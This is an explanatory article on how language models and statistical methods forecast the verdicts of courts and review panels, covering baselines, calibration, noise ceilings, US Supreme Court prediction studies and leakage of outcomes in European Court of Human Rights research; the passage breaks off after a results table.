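# How well language models predict the verdicts of committees, juries and review boards

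## What it means to predict a panel's verdict

The members of a court, jury, scientific review board, regulator's advisory committee or prize committee study a body of material and give one joint answer, such as guilty or not guilty, accept or reject, or approve or refuse. Lawyers have long predicted these answers for their clients from experience. Social scientists predict them with statistics, and *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) dates the first computational studies of judges' votes to the 1940s and 1950s. The newest tool is the large language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and can take in the whole file instead of a few facts about it.

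A panel is any group of people that issues a joint verdict. Panels work in much the same way everywhere. The members receive a file and vote on it or score it, and a rule combines their votes or scores into a verdict. The rule can be mechanical, as at the US Supreme Court, where a majority of the nine justices decides. It can also leave room for judgment. At ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, three or four reviewers usually score each paper, the authors respond, the reviewers may revise their scores, and a senior reviewer called the area chair weighs the result. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, point out that very high or very low average scores usually decide the verdict, while borderline papers can go either way. One file can also produce several verdicts. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026),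 in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, counted an average of two and a half separate claims per judgment at the UK Employment Tribunal, where a worker can win on unpaid wages and lose on discrimination in the same case.

The idea that law is a matter of prediction goes back to Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge who later sat on the Supreme Court. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he argued that people consult lawyers to find out when the state is likely to use force against them, and that the object of legal study is therefore "prediction". He imagined a "bad man" who cares nothing for morality and only wants to know what the courts will do to him, and he defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Legal scholars call this the prediction theory of law, and *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture on the essay, puts it first among Holmes's central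 ideas.

H. L. A. Hart and other philosophers of law objected that Holmes described law only as an outside observer would see it. People who accept a rule use it to decide what they should do, and a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict her own vote. Stiglitz adds that Holmes's view has an awkward consequence, because if law is only what we can predict, there is less law wherever our predictions are poor.

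### Forecasting, recognising and judging

Research on courts is often called legal judgment prediction, but much of it does not forecast verdicts. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, attribute the confusion partly to vocabulary, since "prediction" in machine learning means attaching a label to an item, whether or not the event lies in the future. Most studies give a model the facts from a published judgment and have it supply the outcome, which appears in the same document. But a court writes that account of the facts with its decision in view, having already settled whose story to believe and which facts bear on the rule it applies. Watson and colleagues give examples of the traces this leaves, such as evidence that was "not accepted" or a party who "failed to establish" an allegation. This is called leakage, because the information did not exist before the verdict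 and a lawyer advising a client before the hearing would not have it. Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of 171 papers used data fit for forecasting.

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, proposed separate names for three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the text of a judgment. Outcome-based judgement categorisation means sorting judgments by outcome using the rest of their text. Outcome forecasting means predicting the verdict using only information available beforehand. Excluding later information takes some care even with good data. Stiglitz uses only information available by the end of oral argument and leaves out even the date of the decision, because a divided court may take longer to rule.

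Predicting a panel's verdict is also different from saying what the right decision would be. A forecaster has to allow for the panel's habits, including ones that no member would offer as a reason. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four general language models on every argued case of the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment, with little analysis of the particular case. That is acceptable in a forecast but not in legal advice on the merits. Conversely, a sound legal argument may be a bad guide to what a court will decide when it makes law as well as applying it.

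### Baseline and skill

Suppose a court reverses the lower court in 70% of its cases. Anyone who always says "reverse", without opening a file, will be right 70% of the time. That figure is the baseline, and it makes an accuracy of 75% at this court much less impressive than it sounds. The skill score expresses the difference as the share of the baseline's errors that a predictor removes:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

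Here it comes to 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than the blind rule, and a negative score means worse.

In the Supreme Court term that began in October 2024, the Court reversed in 41 of 56 cases, so always predicting reversal would have been right 73% of the time. Stiglitz's own model was right in 46 cases, or 82%. It made 10 errors instead of 15, which gives it a skill score of one third. That is a real improvement, though it rests on five cases. In eight of the ten errors, the model predicted a reversal but the Court upheld the lower court, so the model also relied on the base rate.

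Comparing accuracy figures from different panels tells us little without their baselines. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested models on a set of ICLR papers with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where random guessing gets 50%. The best model reached 68%, a skill score of 0.37. At the court that reverses 70% of the time, 68% would be worse than always predicting reversal. The balanced test set also makes "accept" predictions look more reliable than they would be at a conference that rejects most papers. If 30 of 100 papers are accepted and a model correctly labels 68% of the acceptances and 68% of the rejections, it will predict "accept" for about 20 of the 30 accepted papers and about 22 of the 70 rejected ones, so more than half of its "accept" predictions will be wrong. *PaperScorer* reports that 47% of these predictions are right at ICLR's real acceptance rate.

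For individual votes, "always reverse" is probably too easy a rule to beat, because anyone who follows the Supreme Court can guess how most justices will vote. A better blind rule ignores the case file but considers who is voting. Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics, made this kind of comparison for the 2025 term, testing measures of the justices' questions at oral argument against ideological scores and simple rules.

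### Calibration and the Brier score

Many predictors give a probability, such as a 75% chance of reversal. Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a prediction is, so these probabilities are tested for calibration instead. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the verdicts occur. For example, about three in four of the verdicts it gives a 75% chance should occur.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. At the court with the 70% reversal rate, a forecaster who says "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated but no use to any client. Suppose a second forecaster gives five of ten cases a 100% chance of reversal and the other five a 40% chance. If the court reverses in all of the first five and in two of the others, this forecaster is also calibrated and far more useful.

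The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability of reversal and the outcome, which is 1 if the court reversed and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says "70%" scores 0.21, and the other scores 0.12. Always saying "50%" scores 0.25, whatever the court's reversal rate.

On individual votes, Stiglitz reports a Brier score of 0.17 for the model, about half the 0.35 for a rule that predicts reversal with certainty for every vote. That rule is a weak baseline, since no sensible forecaster would claim certainty. About 65% of the votes were for reversal, and a rule that gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score about 0.23. The model still beats this rule, but by much less. For whole cases, the model scores 0.16, against about 0.20 for the equivalent rule.

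Another common measure, expected calibration error, sorts the forecasts into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and averages the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin. It needs many verdicts. Stiglitz had about 500 votes, enough for ten bins, and found an average gap of roughly six percentage points. The 56 cases were enough for only three bins, and the average gap was nine points.

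### Votes and verdicts

Vote-level accuracy is the share of individual votes that a predictor gets right, and case-level accuracy is the share of final verdicts it gets right. The two can differ widely. If a court votes 5–4 to reverse, a forecast that is wrong about only one justice in the majority gets eight of the nine votes right but the verdict wrong. If the court reverses unanimously and the forecast was 5–4 for reversal, four votes are wrong but the verdict is right. A forecast can even get only one vote right in a 5–4 case and still predict the correct verdict, if it is wrong about four justices on each side.

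Which of two predictors does better can therefore depend on the measure. For the 2024 term, Stiglitz compares the model with FantasySCOTUS, a website where people compete to forecast the Court. The human crowd correctly predicted about 80% of votes and 76% of cases, while the model correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases. A litigant will care about accuracy on cases, and a scholar who studies voting blocs will care about accuracy on votes.

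Forecasts of individual votes must be combined to get a probability for the verdict. Stiglitz does this by simulation, drawing a vote for each justice at the stated probability, counting the votes, and repeating many times to see how often each side wins. The verdict's probability also depends on how much the members tend to vote together. If nine members each have a 60% chance of voting to reverse, and they vote independently, a majority reverses about 73% of the time. If they always vote the same way, the figure is 60%. Members of real panels talk to one another and form blocs, so a forecaster who treats their votes as independent will tend to be too sure of the verdict.

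### The noise ceiling

Some errors are beyond any predictor's power to avoid, because a second panel would sometimes decide the same file differently. Let p be the chance that a randomly drawn panel approves a given file. A predictor who sees only the file has to name one outcome. "Approve" is right with probability p and "reject" with probability 1 − p, so the best possible accuracy on that file is the larger of the two. The noise ceiling is the average over all files:

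ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

Ishida and colleagues work with the complement, the average of min(p, 1 − p). Statisticians call this the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach.

If half the files have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.5, the ceiling on accuracy is 70%, and neither more data nor a better model will raise it. This panel approves 70% of its files, so always predicting "approve" reaches the ceiling, and no model can beat that baseline. If instead half the files have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the baseline is 50% and the ceiling is 90%, so an accuracy of 70% would be mediocre.

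Nobody observes p directly, since most files are judged only once. When organisers send the same files to two panels, they can count how often the panels disagree, and the expected rate is the average of 2p(1 − p) across the files. For the panel with the 70% ceiling, this is 34%. A second panel would therefore match the first only 66% of the time, less often than the best predictor, because the second panel's verdicts are also partly random. The disagreement rate alone does not determine the ceiling. A rate of 34% is consistent with a ceiling of 66% if some files are certain and the rest are 50/50, and with a ceiling of 78% if every file is equally uncertain. To estimate the ceiling, researchers have to assume something about how p varies between files, as Konan and colleagues did to reach a rough 80% for machine-learning papers.

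The ceiling also depends on what the predictor knows. It is higher for someone who knows which judges will sit, or who has heard them question the lawyers, than for someone who has only the file. At the Supreme Court the same nine justices hear nearly every case, so p can only mean the chance that the same justices would have decided otherwise on another day, which no experiment can measure.

Estimates of the ceiling on accuracy can also be wrong. Ishida and colleagues found an image classifier that made fewer errors than their estimated minimum. They attributed this to the human labels behind the estimate, because the labelers saw shrunken copies of the pictures and were less certain as a result. When a study of panels reports an accuracy above the ceiling, either the estimate is wrong or information about the verdicts has leaked to the model.

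### Coded features, fine-tuning and prompting

The oldest way to predict a verdict is to code each file as a list of features and fit a statistical model to past verdicts. Ruger and colleagues, who tested an algorithm against legal experts on the Supreme Court's 2002 term, used six features, including the issue area, the type of petitioner and the ideological direction of the lower court's ruling. Such models are easy to inspect, but people usually have to do the coding, and the model can't use anything the codes leave out.

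Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on general text and trains it further on one panel's files and verdicts. Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available model, on the Supreme Court terms from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on the next term. Konan and colleagues used 25,000 ICLR papers and measured the probabilities that the model gave to the words "Accept" and "Reject". The method needs a long record of past verdicts, and that record goes out of date. A model that Konan and colleagues trained on papers up to 2025 did poorly on those from 2026.

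With prompting, the researcher gives a general model the file and asks for a verdict, with no extra training. This is convenient where past verdicts are scarce, but the threshold for acceptance is often hard to set. On the balanced ICLR test, the share of papers that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted ranged from 10% to 74% depending on the setup, even though its ratings put the papers in a fairly sensible order. The model's training data may also have included the verdicts. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognised many of the papers, but after correcting for its bias towards acceptance, they found that its supposed recollections of the decisions were no more accurate than chance.

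Konan and colleagues also tested all three methods on the same ICLR papers. Coded features such as length and references to figures gave 61.1% accuracy, the best prompted model 65.6%, and the best fine-tuned model 68.3%. Against the 50% baseline, those are skill scores of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.37. Crude measurements of a paper that ignore its argument therefore achieve about three-fifths of the best model's improvement over the baseline.

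## The United States Supreme Court

Researchers have studied the US Supreme Court more than any other panel, using coded features, fine-tuning and prompting. It suits this work because the same nine justices sit in nearly every case and their votes are public. The public can also read the lower court's ruling, the briefs (the written arguments) and the transcript of oral argument, where the justices question each side's lawyer. The usual task is to predict whether the Court will reverse or affirm the lower court's ruling, and how each justice will vote.

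The cases are difficult because the justices choose which appeals to hear and, as Stiglitz notes, tend to pick disputes in which sound legal arguments conflict. They are also more likely to take a case if they suspect that the lower court got it wrong, so they reverse more often than they affirm. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, puts the historical success rate of the petitioner, the side that appealed, at 66% or more. The Court decides only fifty to sixty argued cases a term, so two or three verdicts can noticeably change a forecaster's score for the year.

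### Early algorithms and the crowd

Ruger and colleagues tested their algorithm against 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers in forecasting cases from the 2002 term. The algorithm used six facts about each case: the regional appeals court it came from, the issue area, the type of petitioner, the type of opposing party, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim. Each expert forecast only cases in their own field. The experts made their forecasts before oral argument, so they had roughly the same information as the algorithm. Stiglitz reports that the algorithm got 75% of the cases right and the individual experts 59%. Taking the experts' majority view in each case raised their score to 66%.

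The experts and the algorithm were about equally accurate on individual votes, at 67 to 68%, but the experts' mistakes fell more often on the votes that decided the case. Their 59% accuracy on case outcomes is also below the petitioner's historical win rate, so they would probably have done better by always predicting "reverse". Pooling their forecasts only raised their accuracy to about that win rate.

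The algorithm was limited because Ruger and colleagues designed it for a bench whose membership had not changed for years, and it used its forecasts for some justices as inputs for others. Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) wanted a method that would still work when the justices changed. They used a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, and applied it to the Court's history one term at a time, so that it learned only from the past. From 1816 to 2015 it correctly predicted 70.2% of decisions and 71.9% of justices' votes. Its inputs included the timing of the decision, which nobody knows when oral argument ends.

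Stiglitz retrained both methods and tested them on the 2024 term, when always predicting "reverse" would have been right 73% of the time. The random forest got 75% of cases right, and 73% without the inputs that become available only after argument. The 2002 algorithm, slightly simplified, got 72%. By this test, neither method predicts current verdicts much better than "always reverse" does, although both do slightly better than it on justices' votes. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) correctly predicted 74% of cases from 2005 to 2015 by adding features of the oral argument. But they split cases randomly into training and test sets, so their model could learn a term's tendencies from other cases in the same term.

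Human crowds have generally beaten these algorithms. Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, the prediction league, in 2009, and he recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that its best players got up to 85% of cases right. Choosing the best players after the term ends partly selects for luck, but the same player won in both the 2022 and 2023 terms, which would be very unlikely by luck alone. The players also have more information than an algorithm that uses nothing after oral argument. They can read the commentary, follow the politics, notice how long a ruling is taking and change their forecasts until shortly before it arrives.

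The table compares these predictors on the 2024 term, using the figures Stiglitz reports. The skill scores measure each predictor's case-level accuracy against the 73% baseline.

| Predictor | Votes | Cases | Skill on cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% | 0.33 |
| The same model without oral argument | 70% | 71% | −0.07 |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% | 0.10 |
| Katz and colleagues' method | 68% | 75% | 0.07 |
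| Katz and colleagues' method, only inputs known at argument | 68% | 73% | 0 |
| Ruger and colleagues' method | 68% | 72% | slightly below 0 |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% | 0 |

### A model fine-tuned on fifteen years of cases

Stiglitz calls the fine-tuned Llama model the Experience Model, after Holmes's remark that the life of the law has been experience and not logic. The data cover about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes, starting with the term in which Justice Kagan joined the Court. Older cases would have added training data, but they are less useful for predicting the present Court's decisions.

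For each case, Stiglitz collected the lower court's ruling, the briefs from the parties and from interested outsiders, and the transcript of the argument. Because these documents contain too much irrelevant detail, the model receives only a structured summary of their main points, which general-purpose language models extract. The summary covers the legal stakes, such as how the Court's choice of one rule over another would affect other institutions. It also records how often each justice questioned each side, how friendly or hostile the questions were, and who interrupted whom. The model receives no press coverage or expert opinion.

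The Experience Model then takes one justice and one case at a time and gives the probability that the justice will vote to reverse. Fine-tuning took three to four hours on a single high-end chip. The quality of the summaries mattered more than the training settings, and fixing one fault in the format of the training data raised accuracy by two to four percentage points. To get a verdict, Stiglitz simulates the votes with a shared random factor that makes the justices tend to vote together.

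The training and test cases are strictly separated. The fine-tuning used nothing from the 2024 term, and Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before that term opened, so it could not have been trained on the verdicts. The extraction step is the weak point. If the general-purpose models that wrote the summaries were trained on text published after the rulings, their summaries could reflect the Court's decisions, even though the source documents did not.

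The model's lead over "always reverse", 46 cases to 41, comes from a small number of forecasts. The two differ only when the model predicts an affirmance, which it did nine times, seven of them correctly. Nine cases drawn at random from that term would have included two or three affirmances, so the model clearly had some ability to predict which rulings the Court would uphold. It is less certain that the model is better than "always reverse", because nine coin tosses would get seven or more of those cases right about 9% of the time. The model's lead over the human crowd is even smaller. In the 54 cases for which Stiglitz breaks down both records by the size of the majority, the model got 44 right and the crowd 42.

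The Court affirmed in 15 cases, and the model missed eight of them. It correctly predicted only one of the six unanimous affirmances and neither of the two 5–4 affirmances. The unanimous rulings it missed include the one against TikTok. According to Stiglitz, this is because the model defaults to "reverse" when it finds little in the case to go on. That default is sensible while the Court's reversal rate holds steady, but it will cause more mistakes when the rate falls. Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* reports that in the 2025 term the justices found fault with the appeals courts less often than in the preceding terms.

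The model's probabilities are useful even where its yes-or-no forecasts are not. Every forecast to which it gave a probability of at least 75% was right. Stiglitz finds that the forecasts are consistent with a bell curve centred on a 65% chance of reversal with a standard deviation of 15 points, which would put about a quarter of them, or some 14 cases, above 75%. A lawyer could reasonably give those forecasts more weight than the rest, although 14 cases are too few to show that such forecasts are always right.

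### What oral argument adds

Political scientists have often dismissed oral argument as a ceremony that seldom changes the result, but the justices disagree. Shortly after joining the Court, Chief Justice Roberts examined 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time. This suggests that the questions predict the result very well, but it doesn't show how much they add to what a good forecaster would already know from the briefs.

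To answer this, Stiglitz trained a second model on the same cases without the argument features. Its accuracy on votes fell from 74% to 70%. On verdicts it fell from 82% to 71%, or from 46 correct cases to 40, one fewer than always predicting "reverse" would get. The second model identified only three of the 15 affirmances. The full model's advantage over always predicting "reverse" therefore depends on information from oral argument. Clients must decide whether to appeal months before argument, so the second model's accuracy is the relevant figure for them.

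Adding the oral argument raised the model's accuracy by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and by a modest amount for Roberts and Kagan. It made almost no difference for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh, and in a few instances lowered accuracy slightly. Without the argument, the model predicted only about 55% of Gorsuch's votes correctly, an unusually low figure that suggests the rest of the file is a poor guide to how he thinks. Sotomayor and Jackson were about as predictable as their colleagues without the argument, so the more likely reason for their gains is that their questions are candid.

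The benefit of oral argument varied similarly by subject. It improved the model's predictions in criminal procedure, free speech, due process and union cases, but not in economic or civil rights cases. These results don't show that the lawyers changed any justice's mind. A justice may have already decided from the briefs and revealed that in questions, which would help the model just as much.

Human observers can also misread an argument. Feldman describes three cases from the 2025 term that observers predicted with varying success. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, on the Voting Rights Act, press reports after the argument correctly identified the direction of the ruling. In *Trump v. Barbara*, on birthright citizenship, observers correctly expected the administration to lose but were less sure which justices would be in the majority. In *Chatrie v. United States*, on police use of phone location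 data, the Associated Press thought the Court was inclined to allow the practice, but the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search under the Constitution.

Some lawyers now use AI to rehearse oral arguments. Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026) describes a test in which models read the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, and predict what a particular justice will say next. The researchers score the results on 20 measures of realism and usefulness for practice. Even a very realistic rehearsal could not fully replace the hearing for a forecaster, because a justice's real questions can show what that justice thinks of the case, while simulated questions draw on the file and the justice's past behaviour.

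### Which justices and which cases

Stiglitz finds that the two most liberal justices, Sotomayor and Jackson, are the easiest to predict by raw accuracy, at 86%, and that Alito is the hardest, at 67%. Roberts and Kavanaugh, whose votes often decide cases, are the next easiest after the two liberals. This pattern fits poorly with a well-known theory in political science that justices vote mainly on ideology, because under that theory the most conservative justices should be as predictable as the most liberal.

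Each justice has a different baseline, which is the accuracy a forecaster would get by predicting "reverse" for that justice every time. It depends on how often the justice voted to reverse, which can be calculated from Stiglitz's error rates to within a vote or so.

| Justice | Voted to reverse | Model's accuracy | Errors, always "reverse" | Errors, model | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 70% | 86% | 17 | 8 | 0.53 |
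| Jackson | 71% | 86% | 16 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Gorsuch | 55% | 70% | 24 | 16 | 0.33 |
| Thomas | 59% | 70% | 23 | 17 | 0.26 |
| Alito | 56% | 67% | 24 | 18 | 0.25 |
| Kagan | 64% | 71% | 20 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Roberts | 73% | 77% | 15 | 13 | 0.13 |
| Barrett | 66% | 70% | 19 | 17 | 0.11 |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The order of the justices changes considerably. Kavanaugh looks predictable only because he votes to reverse so often, and the model does no better on him than the blind rule. It does better on Alito and Thomas than its low accuracy on them suggests. This test therefore supports an ideological explanation more than the raw figures do, since the model has the least skill with three justices near the Court's centre. But each row is based on about 56 votes, so a difference of two or three errors between justices means little. Even on raw accuracy, the gap between Sotomayor and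 Kagan is not statistically significant.

Some of the model's mistakes on Alito and Thomas seem to come from relying too heavily on simple generalizations about how they vote. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court held that a law against false statements does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. The model predicted that both justices would side against the defendant, as they usually do, but they followed the wording of the statute. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The model predicted that both would oppose the law on First Amendment grounds, but they voted to uphold it, and Thomas wrote the opinion.

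The results by subject also need to be compared with a baseline. The model was right in all eight civil rights cases, all three due process cases and 11 of the 12 cases on judicial power, which concern matters such as who may bring a claim. It was right in 12 of 16 economic cases and six of ten criminal procedure cases. In the economic cases it predicted reversal every time, so its 75% accuracy is the same as the reversal rate. Always predicting reversal would also have been right in six of the ten criminal procedure cases. Stiglitz suggests that the law may be less settled in the areas where the model does badly, but testing this would take a larger sample than ten criminal procedure cases. He also uses the forecasts to test Priest and Klein's theory that disputes reaching trial tend to be close calls.

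Some close votes are as easy to predict as unanimous ones. The model got 89% of the 6–3 cases right and 87% of the unanimous ones. Many 6–3 cases follow the familiar ideological division, which makes them easier to predict. The model did worst on 7–2 cases, at 60%. The FantasySCOTUS crowd had almost the same results, with 89% for 6–3 cases, 87% for unanimous ones and 50% for 7–2. Two very different methods were less accurate on the same kinds of case, so the difficulty probably comes more from the cases than from the methods.

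The model was right in 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May. One reason is that the justices' positions are often well known in controversial cases. Law360's *Breaking Down The Vote* describes stark ideological divisions in the last few days of June 2026. A forecaster can't use the month of a ruling, because nobody knows it at the time of argument, but can often tell which cases will divide the Court along familiar lines.

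### General-purpose models

Fine-tuning requires a collection of past cases and some technical work, while most lawyers who want a forecast will just ask a chatbot. In one of two studies that tested how well this works, Stiglitz, Amit Haim and colleagues (2026) prompted several general models to predict the cases of the 2023 term. The models got between 76% and 82% right, slightly behind the human crowd that year. The best of them matched the Experience Model's score without any special training, though on a different term with its own reversal rate. The Court had decided those cases by the summer of 2024, so the training data of any model trained on later text could have included the verdicts.

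Stillwell and Harrington avoided most of that problem by using the 2025 term, which began after all four of their models had been released. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 on every case argued that term. They conclude that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but that the usual measures overstate the models' ability.

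Six of the Supreme Court's nine justices are conservatives and three are liberals, so a forecaster can guess which result the conservatives would prefer and predict a 6–3 vote for it. If the case does divide that way, all nine votes will be right. If the Court unanimously reaches the result the conservatives prefer, the verdict and six of the nine votes will still be right. The forecaster then scores 67% on votes despite missing the most important fact about the case, which is that the justices all agreed.

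In an older experiment, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and all nine justices' past votes, ignoring what the case was about. They got 83% of the votes right, according to *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on AI for resolving disputes. Their method can't forecast a decision, because nobody knows the other eight votes in advance. But its accuracy shows how closely votes follow the justices' alignment with one another, so the nine votes in a case are far from nine separate tests of a model's legal understanding. The 501 votes in Stiglitz's test therefore provide much less evidence than 501 unrelated forecasts would.

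Stillwell and Harrington also found that the models predicted too many ideologically divided rulings, most often in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. In the previous term, 23 of the 54 cases that Stiglitz breaks down by vote were unanimous and only nine were 6–3. That term, the conservatives split in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a dispute about a federal agency's powers. Some held that the challenger had no right to judicial review, while others, including Alito and Thomas, wanted to decide the case on its merits. A prediction based only on which side conservatives favour will miss such a split. News coverage may be part of the cause of the models' error, since they learn from much more writing about the Court's ideological battles than about its procedural rulings.

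It also matters whether the prompt asks for a prediction or a ruling. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had 40 models rule on 1,749 Supreme Court cases as if they were judges, then compared their choices with the justices' votes. This measures the models' own leanings. A user who asks a chatbot how a case should come out, and treats the answer as a forecast, is unknowingly measuring the same thing.

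The four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested are no longer the strongest available, and AI forecasting has since improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best systems equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general models are about six months behind specialised ones. These tests are not about courts, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to predicting how the justices will rule. But they make it likely that the results from 2025 models understate what a current model could do.

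### Forecasts made before the ruling

The surest protection against leakage is to publish a forecast before the verdict exists. The Economist began doing this in the summer of 2025 with SCOTUSbot, a tool that asks language models to forecast the Court's headline cases. For the 2025 term it also invited the public to compete against the models in Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*. In early April 2026, SCOTUSbot forecast that President Trump would lose the birthright citizenship case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. He lost, but the forecast was not a hard one, since the Washington Post had described the administration's chances as extremely low even before the argument. Headline cases are also an unrepresentative sample, and they may overstate a model's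 accuracy if, as in Stiglitz's results, the Court's most controversial cases are among its most predictable.

*Chatrie* was a better test, because informed opinion pointed the other way. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's data on the phones near the scene. The warrant was probably unconstitutional, but the trial judge allowed the evidence because the officer had relied on the warrant in good faith. Fourteen of the 15 appeals court judges agreed that the evidence was admissible, but the court was evenly divided on whether collecting the data was a search.

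National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026), published on 17 June 2026 while the case was pending, reports forecasts from three commercial legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. Each product received the same case documents, including the briefs and argument transcript, and the same prompt to act as the justices and decide the case. All three predicted that the Court would reverse. Two predicted a 5–4 vote, with Roberts and Gorsuch joining the three liberals. The third predicted a 7–2 vote, with Kavanaugh and Barrett also in the majority.

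The Court ruled 6–3 that the police had carried out a search. All three products had predicted that outcome on the main constitutional question, contrary to the press's reading of the argument. None predicted the right count, though. They gave two different forecasts, and the actual majority fell between them. The ruling didn't settle everything the products had been asked about, because a court can find a search unconstitutional and still allow the evidence if the police acted in good faith. Two of the products expected both Alito and Barrett to rely on this good-faith exception, at least as a fallback.

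The test covered one case, with one run of each product, and National Law Review says that a correct answer would not prove that the products can forecast. The rule "always reverse" would also have predicted a reversal. Unlike that rule, the products described which justices were in doubt and why. Their predictions matched on seven of the nine votes and differed on Kavanaugh and Barrett, where they gave different weight to the fact that no judge had supervised the later stages of the data collection. A lawyer preparing the case could have used that information, whichever way the Court ruled.

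## The European Court of Human Rights and the problem of leaked outcomes

Most courts publish far less before they rule than the US Supreme Court does, which is why many researchers test their models on the judgments themselves. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg also publishes summaries of some cases years before it decides them. Researchers can therefore give a model either text and compare the results to see how much using the judgment matters.

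The Court hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects rights such as free expression and a fair trial. Individuals bring nearly all of these complaints. The judges decide whether the state violated each article that the complaint raises, and a model's usual task is to predict "violation" or "no violation".

### An accuracy of 79%

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues trained a text classifier on 584 judgments about torture and inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The classifier counted words and short phrases, grouped phrases that tend to occur together into topics, and learned which words, phrases and topics went with each outcome. They removed the ruling from the text and tested the classifier only on cases it had not trained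 on. The best version got 79% right. They had chosen equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the baseline was 50% and the skill score was 0.58.

The result attracted headlines about robot judges. Legal Futures' *The robot judge* quotes Aletras as saying that the team did not expect AI to replace judges or lawyers, but thought it could pick out the complaints most likely to succeed. The Court, which has long delays, could then hear those complaints first.

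The account of the circumstances of the case was the most useful part of the judgment, giving about 76% accuracy on its own. The section on the law gave only 62%, partly because many of the judgments had no such section. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But that conclusion depends on the account of the circumstances being independent of the ruling, and the Court writes both.

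### How the result gets into the facts

The Court writes the facts section of a judgment after deciding the case and leaves out whatever no longer matters, so the section can contain clues to the outcome without stating it. Suppose a prisoner complains that guards beat him, and the government replies that he fell. His application contains only his version. The government then gives its own, and each side adds documents to answer the other. If the judges believe the prisoner, the facts section may describe his medical report at length, but if they find too little evidence, it may focus on the examinations he never asked for. A classifier can then learn that long passages about medical reports go with violations.

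Aletras and colleagues used judgments because they could not get the applications and briefs. They acknowledged that the Court might fit its account of the facts to the outcome, but gave three reasons to think the problem was limited. The Court usually takes its facts from the national courts that heard the case first. It has to appear impartial, so it is unlikely to leave out crucial events. The two sides usually agree on the facts and dispute only their legal significance. These points are reasonable, but they don't show how much of the 79% came from leakage.

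Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues tested this directly in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. They point out that the 2016 input also included some of the Court's own arguments, which refer to the outcome, but their main concern was the facts section. When the Court asks a government to respond to a complaint, it often publishes its questions with a summary of the applicant's account. The researchers matched these summaries to the later judgments and trained three kinds of model twice on the same cases, once with the facts section of the judgment and once with the earlier summary. Each time, they trained the models on older cases and tested them on the next year's. The table gives the best model's result in each test, with skill scores calculated from the number of violations in each year.

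| Year of verdict | Cases | Always "violation" | Facts from the judgment | Earlier summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 519 | 60% | 87% (skill 0.68) | 68% (skill 0.21) |
| 2019 | 540 | 58% | 92% (skill 0.81) | 67% (skill 0.22) |
| 2020 | 509 | 67% | 62% (skill −0.16) | 65% (skill −0.07) |

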